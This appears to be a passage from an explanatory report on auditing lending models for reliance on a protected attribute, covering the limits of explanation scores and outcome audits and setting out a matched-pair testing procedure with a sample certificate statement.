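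With many features, there may be no such applicants. Suppose a rule covers 80% of applicants on each of 50 unrelated features. Only 0.8⁵⁰ of all applicants, about one in 70,000, will satisfy all 50 conditions. A collection of 10,000 decisions will therefore include, on average, only 0.14 other applicants who can test a given rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows as the ranges shrink, and conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions can never audit explanations in the typical high-dimensional case. They think auditing requires access to the model, and perhaps to its training data.

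That result covers methods such as LIME and anchors but not Shapley values, which do not come with a range of similar cases. Built-in scores are even harder to check from outside. An impurity score does not predict any applicant's decision, so an auditor cannot disprove it by collecting decisions. Someone with the trees and training data can recompute the score, but that confirms only the arithmetic. A developer can also make an importance score hide a model's reliance on a feature, so a chart that shows no problem deserves less weight when it comes from the company seeking the certificate.

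Outcome audits don't rely on explanations, but they also suffer from poor access to data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits that only compared results between groups, using models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. They found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as reducing or anonymising individual records, can greatly increase the error in these comparisons. Small groups make the problem worse. With 30 applicants from a minority and an approval rate near 50%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation could share poor data and claim to be transparent while hiding its disparities.

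### Using cheap scores in an audit

Built-in scores can be useful as a first screen when a regulator can't test every model. Suppose a regulator oversees the 1,000 imaginary models and can run matched-pair tests on only 200 of them. Testing 200 at random would find about 40 models that rely on the attribute, while testing the 200 that the weaker measure flagged would find 120. That threefold improvement makes the screen worth using, as long as nobody treats the 800 unflagged models as cleared, because 80 of them also rely on the attribute.

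A stricter position is to count a score as evidence only when it flags a feature, because auditors tend to follow up false alarms but not false clearances. This rule is too strict for a measure with a proven detection rate of 95%, since its failure to flag a feature is also informative, but built-in scores have no such record.

Built-in scores can be evidence of what a model relies on. High attention weights picked out influential sentences better than chance, and a split count of zero is conclusive for the column concerned. But built-in scores provide almost no evidence for a certificate about a two-valued attribute in a deep forest. Without a known detection rate, an auditor can't say how far a reading should change anyone's mind, or even in which direction. A bank that wants to use a clean impurity score as evidence should first show, with planted cues, that the score would have detected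 the problem.

An auditor who has a cheap score and limited time could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim, with the attribute, the version of the model, the applicants it covers and the law it is meant to satisfy. If the law concerns outcomes, compare outcomes and leave the importance chart aside.
2. Find out what the chart measures. If it counts splits and the count for the attribute is zero, direct reliance on that column is excluded and only proxies remain.
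3. Test the attribute with at least 300 matched pairs, whatever its score, and add pairs near the cut-off and in small groups.
4. Use the scores to choose further features to test, along with a few picked at random. Change columns together if they jointly predict the attribute.
5. Repeat the tests when the bank retrains the model.

The certificate can then state a result that others could check, for example: "We randomly selected 300 applications received in March and changed only the recorded sex. No decision changed. With 95% confidence, this change would alter fewer than 1% of decisions on similar applications. We did not test for proxies."
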